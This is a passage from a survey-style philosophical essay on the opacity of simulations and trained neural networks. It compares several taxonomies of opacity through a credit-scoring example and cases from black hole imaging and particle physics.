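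Lenhard and Beisbart agree more than their terms suggest. When scientists gain a practical kind of understanding of a model, Lenhard says the model remains opaque, whereas Beisbart would say they have partly overcome its opacity. Beisbart's usage seems closer to what people usually mean by "opacity", but his definition has the drawback of considering only an average scientist who set up the method. The bank's secret tree is hardly opaque by that definition, because the people who built it understand it perfectly well. Humphreys' definition also covers the applicant, to whom the tree is opaque.

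### From simulations to learned models

The argument from the number of steps also applies to training. Nobody could check every multiplication used to train even the small digit network, and no team could come close to doing so for larger models.

It works less well for single predictions. At one multiplication per second, a person could check the digit network's calculation for one image within a working day, so the calculation is not essentially opaque if the multiplications are its relevant elements. But the person would still be in Susan's position. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network has a similar number of weights, yet how it works is fairly easy to understand, so counting steps does not distinguish the two networks.

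Simulations and learned models also differ in what their elements mean. People wrote the climate model's equations, and its variables stand for things such as temperature, so scientists can explain the sea-level figure without following the arithmetic. Nobody assigned a meaning to the weights of a trained network. Zednik notes that many deep networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters, and he thinks these representations are arguably far more useful for explaining what a network does. Scientists therefore roughly know which elements of a simulation are relevant but cannot examine them all, whereas they may not even know what to look for in a network. Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" for neural networks, as Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

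Lenhard's approach may work better for learned models than for simulations, because most learned models take much less computation to run. A loan officer can raise an applicant's income on the form and see the new prediction at once, and several explanation methods do much the same thing automatically. Beisbart's complaint about the computation required is therefore much weaker for these models, but his complaint about precision still applies, since the same change might have a different effect for the next applicant.

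These methods also raise the question of what counts as the agent X. If X is a person working with a computer, a billion multiplications don't prevent X from checking the result. Beisbart mentions the idea that such coupled systems are now the relevant agents, but leaves open what opacity would mean for them.

### Black hole imaging

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine simulations and machine learning within one scientific field. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its astronomers can produce the images without simulations, but they need simulations to interpret them, for example to estimate a black hole's mass. The simulations model hot, magnetised gas moving in very strong gravity.

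For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the astronomers listed eleven observed facts that a good model should reproduce, such as the size of the source and how much it varies over time. None of their standard models reproduced all eleven, though two reproduced the nine that did not concern variability. Six models with less common assumptions reproduced all eleven at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers repeated the analysis with longer simulations.

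Doboszewski and Elder call these models opaque because the astronomers cannot tell why they fail, not merely because they fail. The models may leave out some physics, the astronomers may have measured or applied one of the eleven facts incorrectly, or the simulations may predict one of them poorly for numerical reasons.

Doboszewski and Elder begin with Humphreys, but this judgement relies on a broader idea from Eric Winsberg's work on climate models. Winsberg considers a model opaque to the extent that its makers and users do not fully understand which features account for its successes and failures. A comparison with another black hole, M87\*, shows how much the choice of definition matters. Astronomers simulate M87\* with the same kind of model, presumably in a comparable number of steps, and can point to a clear class of models that reproduces what they observe. If opacity were only a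 matter of unchecked steps, the simulations of both black holes would be about equally opaque.

One could object that some of this opacity is not a property of the simulations. A wrong measurement is not a fault in the simulation, and scientists face similar doubts whenever a test depends on many assumptions at once. Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge this general difficulty, but argue that with a fully transparent model, scientists could at least trace how each assumption affects the output. That would narrow down the possible causes, though it would not reveal a faulty measurement.

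Their discussion of machine learning stays closer to Humphreys. They regard neural networks as opaque because people cannot follow the calculations in a reasonable time. One of their examples is R2D2, a radio astronomy method that uses a series of networks, each of which corrects the previous image. Astronomers can inspect every intermediate image, but each network remains a black box. The process is still opaque under Humphreys' all-or-nothing definition, but under a graded definition such as Beisbart's it could be less opaque than a single network that produces the image directly from the data.

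Doboszewski and Elder are not especially worried about this kind of opacity where astronomers can check the results independently. In one project, a network searched the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails and found 2,487 candidates. The scientists confirmed 1,701 of these without needing to know how the network had recognised them.

They are more concerned about PRIMO, a method that produces sharper images of black holes. It uses dictionary learning, a technique that builds each image from learned patterns and that researchers do not generally consider opaque. But PRIMO learned its patterns from the same kind of simulations that fail for Sagittarius A\*. Any mistaken assumptions in the simulations could therefore affect its images, even if astronomers could follow every step of PRIMO's calculation.

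## Opacity sorted by its source, its level and the person affected

Humphreys defines a process as opaque to someone who does not know some relevant element of it. He left open why the person lacks this knowledge, which part of the system it concerns and what the person needs it for. Others have addressed these questions by sorting opacity according to its source, its level in the system or the person it affects.

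To illustrate all these kinds of opacity, suppose a bank buys its credit-scoring network from a software company, which trained it on the records of 60,000 past borrowers. The network turns 40 facts about an applicant, such as income, date of birth and home address, into a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.7. Anna scores 0.794, so the bank refuses her.

### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

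In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell starts from the position of a person who receives a classification but has little idea how or why an algorithm arrived at it. She traces this opacity to three sources.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company may want to protect its product from competitors or hide something embarrassing. Secrecy is easier to defend when it stops people from gaming the system. A spam filter would soon stop working if spammers knew exactly what it looked for, and applicants who knew the details of the bank's network could learn to exploit it. The remedy is disclosure or, where disclosure would do harm, inspection by an independent auditor who keeps the details confidential.

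Another source of opacity is a lack of technical literacy. Even if the company published its code and weights, most applicants could not understand them, because reading code is a specialist skill. Burrell's remedy is education. Zednik mentions the alternative of relying on people who already have the skill, such as an expert witness in court.

Neither remedy removes the remaining source, which affects experts too. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and the way people reason and interpret meaning. One of her examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain that a 7 has a horizontal bar and a diagonal line, but the network does not divide the task into parts like these. Her other example is a spam filter that adds up the weights it gives to the words in a message. People recognise a typical advance-fee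 fraud by its story, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it, but the filter does not use the story in its calculation.

Burrell sees other answers to this mismatch besides explaining the model. Developers can use fewer features, and institutions can avoid machine learning for especially important decisions. Outsiders can also test a model's outputs for discrimination without understanding its inner workings. For instance, a regulator could compare how often the bank's network refuses men and women with similar finances.

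Keeping the sources apart is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, make a similar point about court cases. Using imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, they argue that an expert may find it very hard to prove a fault even if the defendant cooperates and hands over the documentation, training data and logs.

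Secrecy and lack of training cause ignorance, but naming them does not tell us what anybody is ignorant of. The mismatch comes closer to an explanation. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network gives this explanation some support, because the network is readable and its weights did not come from optimisation, but one example is weak evidence. Burrell does not say which features of optimisation produce the mismatch, and she gives engineers little idea of where in the system to look.

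### Functional, structural and run transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, is mainly concerned with where in a system to look. She sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and considers only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face. Her opening case is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and algorithms discard all but about 100 of them. Some physicists are unhappy about using deep learning for this, because they could no longer reconstruct why it discarded a particular collision.

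Creel distinguishes three levels at which a person can know a computational system:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

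A program can lack functional transparency because no person designed its algorithm. In genetic programming, a computer generates many small programs, keeps those that perform best, swaps parts between them and changes some parts at random. After many rounds, the best program may be so long and unintuitive that nobody can say what its algorithm is. Software written by people can also lack functional transparency. Climate models combine separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers often get them to work together with kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical justification. These kludges may change what a model does even when it appears to follow a tidy algorithm.

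Scientists can also know an algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, used two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, to compute the same function. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Cosmologists had known what the programs were supposed to compute but not how the code did it, so they had functional but not structural transparency.

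A small neural network is the opposite case. Given the weights and an image, a person can follow the response of every neuron and predict the classification. In that sense, they know how the code produces the result. But they don't know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributes, so Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency. She adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides learning and one that the system learns. Developers usually know the first well.

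Even someone who knows both the algorithm and the code may not know what happened in a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program would not reveal this. Similarly, if a faulty form sent Anna's monthly income to the bank's network, which takes an annual figure, the engineers would find the error only by examining her case.

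Run transparency can also occur alone. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network associated with the label "dumbbell". The pictures contained arms as well as weights, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The researchers learned something about the training data without following the network's code or discovering its overall algorithm. Creel counts this as run transparency, which is slightly surprising because the pictures do not show how the network handled any particular photograph. Creel's classification makes more sense if training counts as a run, with the photographs as its input.

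The same reading also applies to her example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These scores often rely on previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores will be biased against that group, and nobody could discover this bias by examining the algorithm or the code.

Creel also argues that following a single calculation is not enough, which counts against both Lipton's simulatability test and Humphreys' idea of tracing a process step by step. Some paths through a program are easy to follow even if the rest is incomprehensible. If the bank's software rejects any form without a date of birth, anyone can trace the path from the blank field to the error message, but they learn nothing from this about how the network scores a complete form. A person also couldn't follow every path, since there may be infinitely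 many possible inputs. They need to know how the parts of the program work together.

Her scheme helps people say precisely what they don't know, but it mostly doesn't explain why they don't know it. Her explanation of why some opacity can't be removed resembles Burrell's. The factors that influence a machine's classification differ in kind and scale from those that people would accept as reasons.

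Functional and structural transparency are also harder to tell apart in trained networks than in ordinary programs. A climate modeller has an algorithm in mind and writes code to carry it out. In the bank's network, the code only multiplies, adds and applies the activation function. Whatever algorithm the network has learned is in the weights, and nobody has a separate description of it to compare with the code.

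### Which questions each person asks

Zednik holds that a system's epistemically relevant elements, those a person can cite in an explanation, can be physical states, mathematical operations or even reasons. He regards explanations of all these kinds as equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. His scheme is meant to identify the elements each stakeholder needs.

For this he borrows a framework that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982 for explaining how brains and other systems process information. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. Researchers ask what a system does and why at the computational level, how it does this at the algorithmic level, and where in the hardware it happens at the implementational level.

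"What" and "why" have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. A what-question is about the function that maps inputs to outputs. For Anna, the answer is that the 40 facts about her produce a score of 0.794. A why-question is about the regularity in the world that this function tracks, such as the tendency of borrowers with irregular incomes to miss payments.

A network can give the right outputs for the wrong reason. In a well-known story, which Zednik thinks is probably apocryphal, a network seemed to learn to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks. But the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

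How-questions are about the steps between input and output. Zednik imagines that a credit-scoring network combines facts into categories that roughly match character traits, so that someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might count as foolhardy. Knowing these categories would help engineers change the network's behaviour. Where-questions arise when a network runs on specialised chips, or when investigators need to recover data from a self-driving car after a crash. They can also be about geography. For example, Anna may want to know which country's laws apply to the server that holds her data.

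Zednik takes his list of stakeholders from a taxonomy by Tomsett and colleagues, who also used a loan system as their example. Applied to Anna's bank, it looks like this:

| Stakeholder | Person in the example | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | What? |
| Executor | Employee who uses the score to decide | Why? |
| Decision-subject | Anna | Why? |
| Data-subject | Past borrower whose record is in the training data | Why? |
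| Examiner | Regulator who checks for discrimination | Why?, sometimes how? |
| Creator | Engineer at the software company | How? and where? |

Four of the six mainly need to know what the network has picked up from the world, so showing them its inner workings might not help. Zednik's account has an advantage here over Burrell's and Creel's schemes, in which the relation between the model and the world hardly appears. But a why-answer in Zednik's sense can be a mere correlation. A regulator might learn that the network gives high scores to people from one district because many past borrowers there did not repay. The regulator would then know what the network relies on, but not whether living in the district affects a person's ability to repay.

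Zednik defines opacity by what people need to know for their roles, so he applies the term even to ordinary ignorance. A clerk who does not know that dates of birth must be entered as YYYYMMDD cannot operate the system properly, so the system is opaque to the clerk in Zednik's sense. A line in the manual would solve this problem, which seems to have little in common with the one engineers face.

A person's role can also be a poor guide to what they are entitled to know. In 2019, Zednik thought that the GDPR might give applicants a right to learn which factors contributed to a decision but not how the system calculated the result. The later Dun & Bradstreet ruling appears to entitle them to at least part of that second explanation.

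### Access to the data, the training and the model

Facchini and Termine find both Burrell's and Creel's taxonomies too coarse. They begin their own with access opacity, which exists when a stakeholder has limited access to elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling a system. Having access to an element means knowing where it is and what role it plays in the whole. So an engineer who has all the weights but does not know what they do lacks access in this sense.

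They name three causes of access opacity, which correspond to Burrell's sources: the designers' disclosure policies, the stakeholder's background knowledge, and the system's complexity, which depends on the type as well as the number of its elements. Their main addition is to divide the system into the training sample (the data), the training engine (the procedures for learning from the data), and the learned model that results.

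The training sample can be opaque even to people who know exactly how the network works. The company might keep the borrowers' records confidential, or there might be too many records to check. Some systems learn in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to find out afterwards which data influenced them. Developers also convert raw data, often irreversibly, into a form that a network can process. If the company replaced each address with a set of numbers and deleted the original, an auditor could not tell which streets the borrowers lived in.

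For the training engine and the learned model, Facchini and Termine use five levels of abstraction that the philosophers Fresco and Primiero devised for describing computational artefacts. For the bank's learned model, they would be roughly as follows:

1. The functional specification describes what the model computes, which is a risk score from 40 facts.
2. The design specification describes the procedure as a series of states, in which the facts enter, each layer responds in turn and the score comes out.
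3. The algorithm design gives the rules for each step, such as multiplying by the weights and adding the bias.
4. The algorithm implementation is the program that carries out these rules.
5. The algorithm execution is the physical process on the company's servers.

Which of the five levels a person needs depends on their knowledge and purposes. A molecular biologist who uses AI to predict cancer will probably be satisfied with the functional specification, while a computer scientist who checks the model's reliability may have to go down to the hardware. An artefact is opaque to people who have limited access to the levels they need.

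These levels are finer than Creel's, but they don't capture what is special about trained networks. Descriptions of the digit network and the Breakout network would look much the same at all five levels, although the Breakout network is far easier to understand. Facchini and Termine could fairly reply that only the digit network is access-opaque, because people know the roles of the neurons in the Breakout network but not in the digit network. But then it is the definition of access that distinguishes the two networks, and the levels add little. The role of a neuron is also hard to separate from its meaning, such as "the ball is moving left", which they treat separately as a matter of semantic opacity.

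### Five problems with one refusal

The differences between the schemes show up most clearly in specific problems that might lie behind Anna's refusal.

| Problem | Burrell | Creel | Zednik | Facchini and Termine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company won't tell Anna which facts count | Secrecy | Set aside | Anna's why-question has no answer | Access opacity of the learned model |
| The loan officer has the code but can't read it | Lack of technical literacy | Set aside | Not opaque if the officer's job does not require how-answers | Opaque only if the officer needs that level |
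| The engineers have every weight but can't say what rule produces 0.794 | Mismatch | No functional transparency | The engineers' how-question has no answer | Access opacity of the learned model |
| One branch recorded late payments as defaults, and nobody noticed | No clear place | No run transparency, if training is a run | The regulator's why-question has an incomplete answer | Access opacity of the training sample |
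| Nobody knows whether Anna's district affects her ability to repay | No place | No place | Partly a why-question | Outside access opacity |

Only the engineers' problem counts as opacity in every column, and most XAI methods address it. The schemes disagree most about the loan officer, and they disagree about what counts as opacity rather than the facts of the case. Burrell counts an inability to read the code as opacity whether or not the person needs to read it, while Zednik counts it only if the person's job requires reading the code.

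Part of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity that Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. People use "opacity" both for properties of AI systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. A programming course could end the loan officer's difficulty without any change to the network. The engineers have already taken such courses, so changing the network is more promising for them.

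Facchini and Termine treat the question about Anna's district separately, as link opacity. The engineers might one day explain, neuron by neuron, how the network arrived at 0.794. The regulator would then know exactly how much the district had counted against Anna, but still wouldn't know whether people who live there are less able to repay a loan.

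## Opacity of training, of predictions and of what was learned

When the bank's engineers say they don't understand their credit-scoring network, they may mean that they don't know how training turned 60,000 borrowers' records into these particular weights, why the weights give Anna a score of 0.794, or which patterns in the records the network has picked up. Stein and Raidl, who study the opacity of training, compare their account with two earlier ones that divide the problem differently, one by the philosopher of science Florian Boge and one by Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen.

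### How a network learns and what it has learned

In 2022 Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity. *H-opacity* (for "how") is not knowing how a network learns, that is, how it changes the function it computes in response to data. *W-opacity* (for "what") is not knowing what the network has learned, or which features of the data make it succeed. Boge applies Humphreys' definition to the process of training in both cases, so he regards them as two sides of one problem.

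He thinks h-opacity is not new, because it comes from the complexity of the computation and simulations have it too. He considers w-opacity new because scientists build simulations and networks in opposite directions. A climate modeller begins with ideas about air and oceans and writes them into a program, so the program contains whatever makes the starting values lead to a certain result. Training a network begins with data, and the network may find features in them that nobody wrote down.

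Boge's main example comes from particle physics. Detectors record low-level quantities, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam. Physicists use these to calculate high-level quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. In 2014 Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson used simulated collisions to compare deep networks with shallow networks and with boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. The shallow networks and the trees did much worse without the high-level quantities. The deep networks beat them using low-level quantities alone, and improved only a little when they also received the high-level ones. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep networks had learned, from the low-level quantities alone, the information that the high-level quantities contain.

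### Are these separate problems?

Boge argues that h-opacity and w-opacity are independent. He counts two features of a process's opacity as independent if researchers can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. He compares this to a function of two variables, O(h, w), where one can hold h fixed and vary w. He then offers one study for each dimension.

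*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, studies how networks learn. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a layer's response always reveals which of two equally common labels is correct, the response and the label share one bit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point, with its information about the input on one axis and its information about the correct output on the other, and tracked how the points moved during training. The inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere, and the analysis did not depend on what the patterns represented. According to the abstract, which Shwartz-Ziv reprinted in his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), training had two phases: the network first reduced its errors quickly, then slowly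 compressed its representation of the input.

Saxe and colleagues soon challenged this result. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that they found compression only in networks whose activation function flattens out at both ends, such as the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh) in the original experiments. When they retrained the same network with ReLU, which returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged, it classified about as well but without compression. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports a reply on the reviewing site OpenReview.net that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Yet Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alemi later found no compression phase in infinitely wide networks, where researchers can compute mutual information.

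Another difficulty is that in many networks without built-in randomness, the true mutual information between the input and a layer can't rise and fall in this way. The measured changes must reflect something else, most likely clustering of the layer's responses. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that Saxe and colleagues reject only the claim that compression is universal, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the findings since then as inconsistent.

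Boge knows that the result depends on the activation function, but he thinks his argument still holds because it needs only a study that addresses how networks learn without referring to what the data are about. That seems right, and the experiments by Saxe and colleagues would serve him just as well.

His other study discusses *data planing*, a method that Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek published in 2018. It removes the information in one variable, and is named after the smoothing of wood with a plane. Suppose 4,000 of the bank's borrowers who repaid and 1,000 of those who defaulted earned between 20,000 and 30,000 euros. Planing would give each of these repayers a weight of 1/4,000 and each of these defaulters a weight of 1/1,000, and would treat every other income band the same way. Both groups would then have the same flat distribution of income, so income alone could not tell them apart. The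 engineers would then train a new network on the reweighted records. If it performed much worse than the original network, income had been important for telling the groups apart.

Chang and colleagues planed simulated data about a hypothetical new particle. In one version of the theory, the particle interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles. Once they had planed away its mass, the network could no longer detect its traces. In the other version, it interacts only with left-handed particles. The network could still detect these traces to some extent after the mass was planed away, but did no better than chance once they also planed away the rapidity difference, which depends on the angles at which the detected particles fly apart. These experiments involve physical quantities and the network's overall performance, but not how its weights developed. Boge concludes that his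 criterion is satisfied.

The criterion shows that researchers can ask the two questions separately, but the answers may still be related. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would also help explain predictions, because training produces the function that makes them. Boge grants that many XAI studies address both dimensions at once, and that researchers who want to reduce w-opacity sometimes find it useful to reduce h-opacity first.

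Data planing is also a limited remedy for w-opacity. Because it uses newly trained networks, it shows which information a network can do without, but the original network may still have used that information. If the bank planed away income, a new network might do nearly as well by relying on home addresses, even though the original had relied on income.

### Discovery without understanding

In both of Boge's physics examples, the researchers worked with simulated data and already knew the relevant physics. They could plane away mass only because they had the concept of mass. Boge thinks that networks could make discoveries that scientists would find very hard to understand if four conditions held together:

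1. Scientists are exploring a field without much guidance from theory.
2. They use an unsupervised model, which learns from data without labels.
3. The model predicts something unexpected.
4. Understanding the discovery requires a radical change in scientists' concepts.

The second condition matters because labels depend on concepts. When physicists label collisions as "signal" or "background", they rely on a theory of what the signal is, which gives them a starting point for explaining what the network finds. An unsupervised model offers no such starting point. One example is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual events badly, so they stand out. In a test by Farina, Nakai and Shih, an autoencoder still detected anomalous particle events when its training data contained some, provided there were not too many.

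Boge expects particle physics to enter such an exploratory phase. Its Standard Model leaves out gravity and dark matter, and experiments have ruled out many of the favoured extensions. If an unsupervised network flagged a new kind of event, physicists would first try to describe it with the concepts they have, which might be the wrong ones. Michael Faraday took about two decades to fully develop the concept of magnetic lines of force. Boge does not claim that the four conditions will be met, or that nobody would make sense of the discovery if they were.

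Boge (2024) develops the worry in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by exploiting accidental cues, as in the story about tanks and weather. An "actually smart Hans" would be a network that succeeds because it has found a real and general pattern for which people have no concept.

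The closest real case in the paper is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its second version predicted two-thirds of the structures to within experimental accuracy. A staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, had said of the first version that it improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. This supports the idea that prediction can advance faster than understanding. But AlphaFold learned from proteins whose structures scientists had already determined, so it doesn't meet all four conditions, and the full scenario remains a conjecture.

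### Which property makes a network opaque?

Søgaard is more interested in what causes opacity than in what scientists might fail to discover. Engineers who blame the wrong property will waste effort changing it. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it predicts output y for input x. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data.

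The two kinds correspond to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of neural networks. Networks are large. They are continuous, meaning they compute with values that can vary smoothly, and nonlinear, meaning their outputs need not change in proportion to their inputs. They are instrumental, because nobody has given their parameters a meaning. They also learn incrementally, from small batches of examples in random order.

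Søgaard adds each property to a transparent model and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from a network would fail as a test if opacity had more than one cause, because the network could stay opaque even if that property had contributed to its opacity.

His transparent models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each group and multiplies the frequencies. Suppose half of all borrowers default. Of those who default, 50% have missed an earlier payment and 60% have irregular incomes. Of those who repay, the figures are 10% and 20%. For an applicant with both features, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and gives a 94% probability of default, which anyone with the records could work out by hand.

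| Property | Søgaard's test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | A small Naive Bayes classifier, which already computes with probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small decision tree, which is already nonlinear | No | No |
| Instrumentality | A small tree that asks about a compound variable, such as mass | No | No |
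| Incrementality | A simple linear classifier whose result depends on the order of the examples | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

Søgaard argues that size can make predictions opaque because short-term memory is limited. A classifier might call a 50-word film review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words eventually exceeds what anyone can keep in mind. But size does not make training opaque, because each parameter of a Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple count from the data.

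A little nonlinearity does not seem to make a procedure hard to follow. Søgaard gives an example with two steps. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by four and adds three if that result is above 15. A reader can fairly easily see that the whole procedure returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Søgaard thinks that a chain of such steps becomes hard to follow only when it is long, and he counts length as a matter of size.

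Instrumentality gets a similar defence. A hidden neuron combines several inputs into one unnamed number, but scientists combine variables all the time. Mass is volume times density, and momentum is mass times velocity. People lose track only when a combination involves too many variables.

Incrementality affects only training-opacity. A network's random initial weights could, by an extraordinary coincidence, match those of a trained network. The untrained network would be just as hard to interpret as the trained one, so Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity does not depend on a model's history. Training-opacity does, and even a network with two parameters can have it, since thousands of examples in an unrecorded order may have affected both parameters.

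Recording the order would help, but it would leave a great deal to summarise. Søgaard estimates at least m × n² interactions for n parameters and m batches, which is about 700 million per batch for the digit network.

### How well the test works

One objection is that the properties might cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that experts usually regard some other learning algorithms as transparent, even though these are also large, instrumental and incremental. One example is the online random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote and updates the trees as new examples arrive.

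This reply weakens his own result. If large online random forests are transparent, size is not enough for inference-opacity. If they are opaque, as his argument about enormous trees implies, what experts usually say is a poor guide, yet he relies on it when he counts Naive Bayes classifiers and some clustering methods as transparent. He would do better to rely only on his further claim that *small* online random forests are transparent. That would show that instrumentality and incrementality together don't cause inference-opacity, but leave open whether they make large models harder to understand than size alone would.

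Large models are not always opaque. A model that averages a million temperature readings has a million parameters, each equal to one millionth, and one sentence explains it completely. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network is a less artificial example. It has far too many weights to remember, even counting only the nonzero ones, but its plan is easy to follow.

Søgaard also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. A formula that Stein and Raidl borrow from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), is a problem for this hypothesis. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another, which becomes the next input. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can check this in a few minutes, but few people could say on inspection why such similar inputs end up so far apart.

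Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, and this model has one, so he would have to change his definition to count the length of its ten-round calculation as size. A model seems to be hard to understand when it has no short description that people can follow, and the number of parameters is only a rough indication of that. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture that trained networks are hard to understand because nobody can compress what the networks have learned.

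### Whether neural networks are uniquely opaque

Søgaard denies that neural networks are opaque in a way that other models are not. Support vector machines and stacked ensembles are also commonly thought to be inference-opaque. He infers that if w-opacity is unique to deep networks, as he takes Boge to claim, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but he doesn't say how.

Much of this disagreement arises because Boge mainly contrasts networks with simulations and traditional scientific models, whereas Søgaard contrasts them with other products of machine learning, so both could be right. In his 2024 paper, Boge accepts that his point may apply to any machine-learning system that combines complex learning with a very flexible functional form, and says that deep networks are just the most prominent kind. The experiment by Baldi and colleagues suggests a difference of degree, since the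 boosted trees were much worse at finding the high-level information on their own. However, it is a single comparison from 2014 and may not hold for other tasks or later methods.

W-opacity and inference-opacity seem to differ. Data planing might convince physicists that a network needs information about a particle's mass, which would reduce its w-opacity. But they still wouldn't know how the weights extract this information or combine it with other information, so the network would remain inference-opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is nearly the reverse. Each parameter has a clear meaning, such as how often defaulters have irregular incomes, but nobody can follow how a million of them add up to a particular prediction.

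### Why training is hard to understand

Søgaard's table leaves out at least one source of training-opacity. The clustering method k-means sorts data into groups around centres that usually start in random places, and the final groups can depend on those starting places. Søgaard says in a note that this makes k-means training-opaque, even when it does not learn incrementally. A result can therefore depend on chance factors other than the order of the examples.

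Stein and Raidl study such dependence more generally. They use *learning opacity* to mean a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the phenomena that result. One is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and still predicts new cases well. They treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather or an animal population. The weights are the system's state, the learning algorithm is the rule by which the state changes, and the training data are the system's environment. They examine three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

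First, training is sensitive to its starting point, and the strategy for drawing the initial weights matters more than their exact values. Kaiming He and colleagues found an image classifier that learned when they drew the initial weights from one bell-shaped distribution but not when they drew them from another that differed in a single parameter. Glorot and Bengio found that, with the tanh activation function, the strategy could change the error on new examples by up to 12%.

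Part of the reason is saturation. The tanh curve has a slope of 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at 3. Since a weight's update is proportional to this slope, the weights feeding a neuron in the flat region hardly change. If many neurons start there, training can become extremely slow or fail.

Engineers who train a model know every initial weight and the exact rule for changing it, whereas weather forecasters struggle with sensitivity to initial conditions because they cannot measure the present state of the air exactly. But according to Stein and Raidl, engineers lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without running the calculation. They have few principled guidelines for choosing a training strategy, so they often guess and try again.

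The second property is feedback. In a real network, each weight's update may depend on all the other weights, which are being updated too. A tiny network with two weights shows the effect. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The input is 1, the correct answer is 6, and the weights start at 1 and 2. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent raises w₁ by 0.8 and w₂ by 0.4. The first weight moves twice as far because the second is twice as large. Both weights have now changed, which changes the size of their next updates.

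Feedback of this kind often prevents scientists from finding a formula for the detailed behaviour of a natural system, and Stein and Raidl suspect it has the same effect on theories of training. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, which brings the usual risks of statistical inference. Stein and Raidl cite a critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result the researchers hope for, and that some findings could not be reproduced. In the dispute over compression, for example, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed two phases in networks with one kind of activation function, but the pattern disappeared when others tried a different kind.

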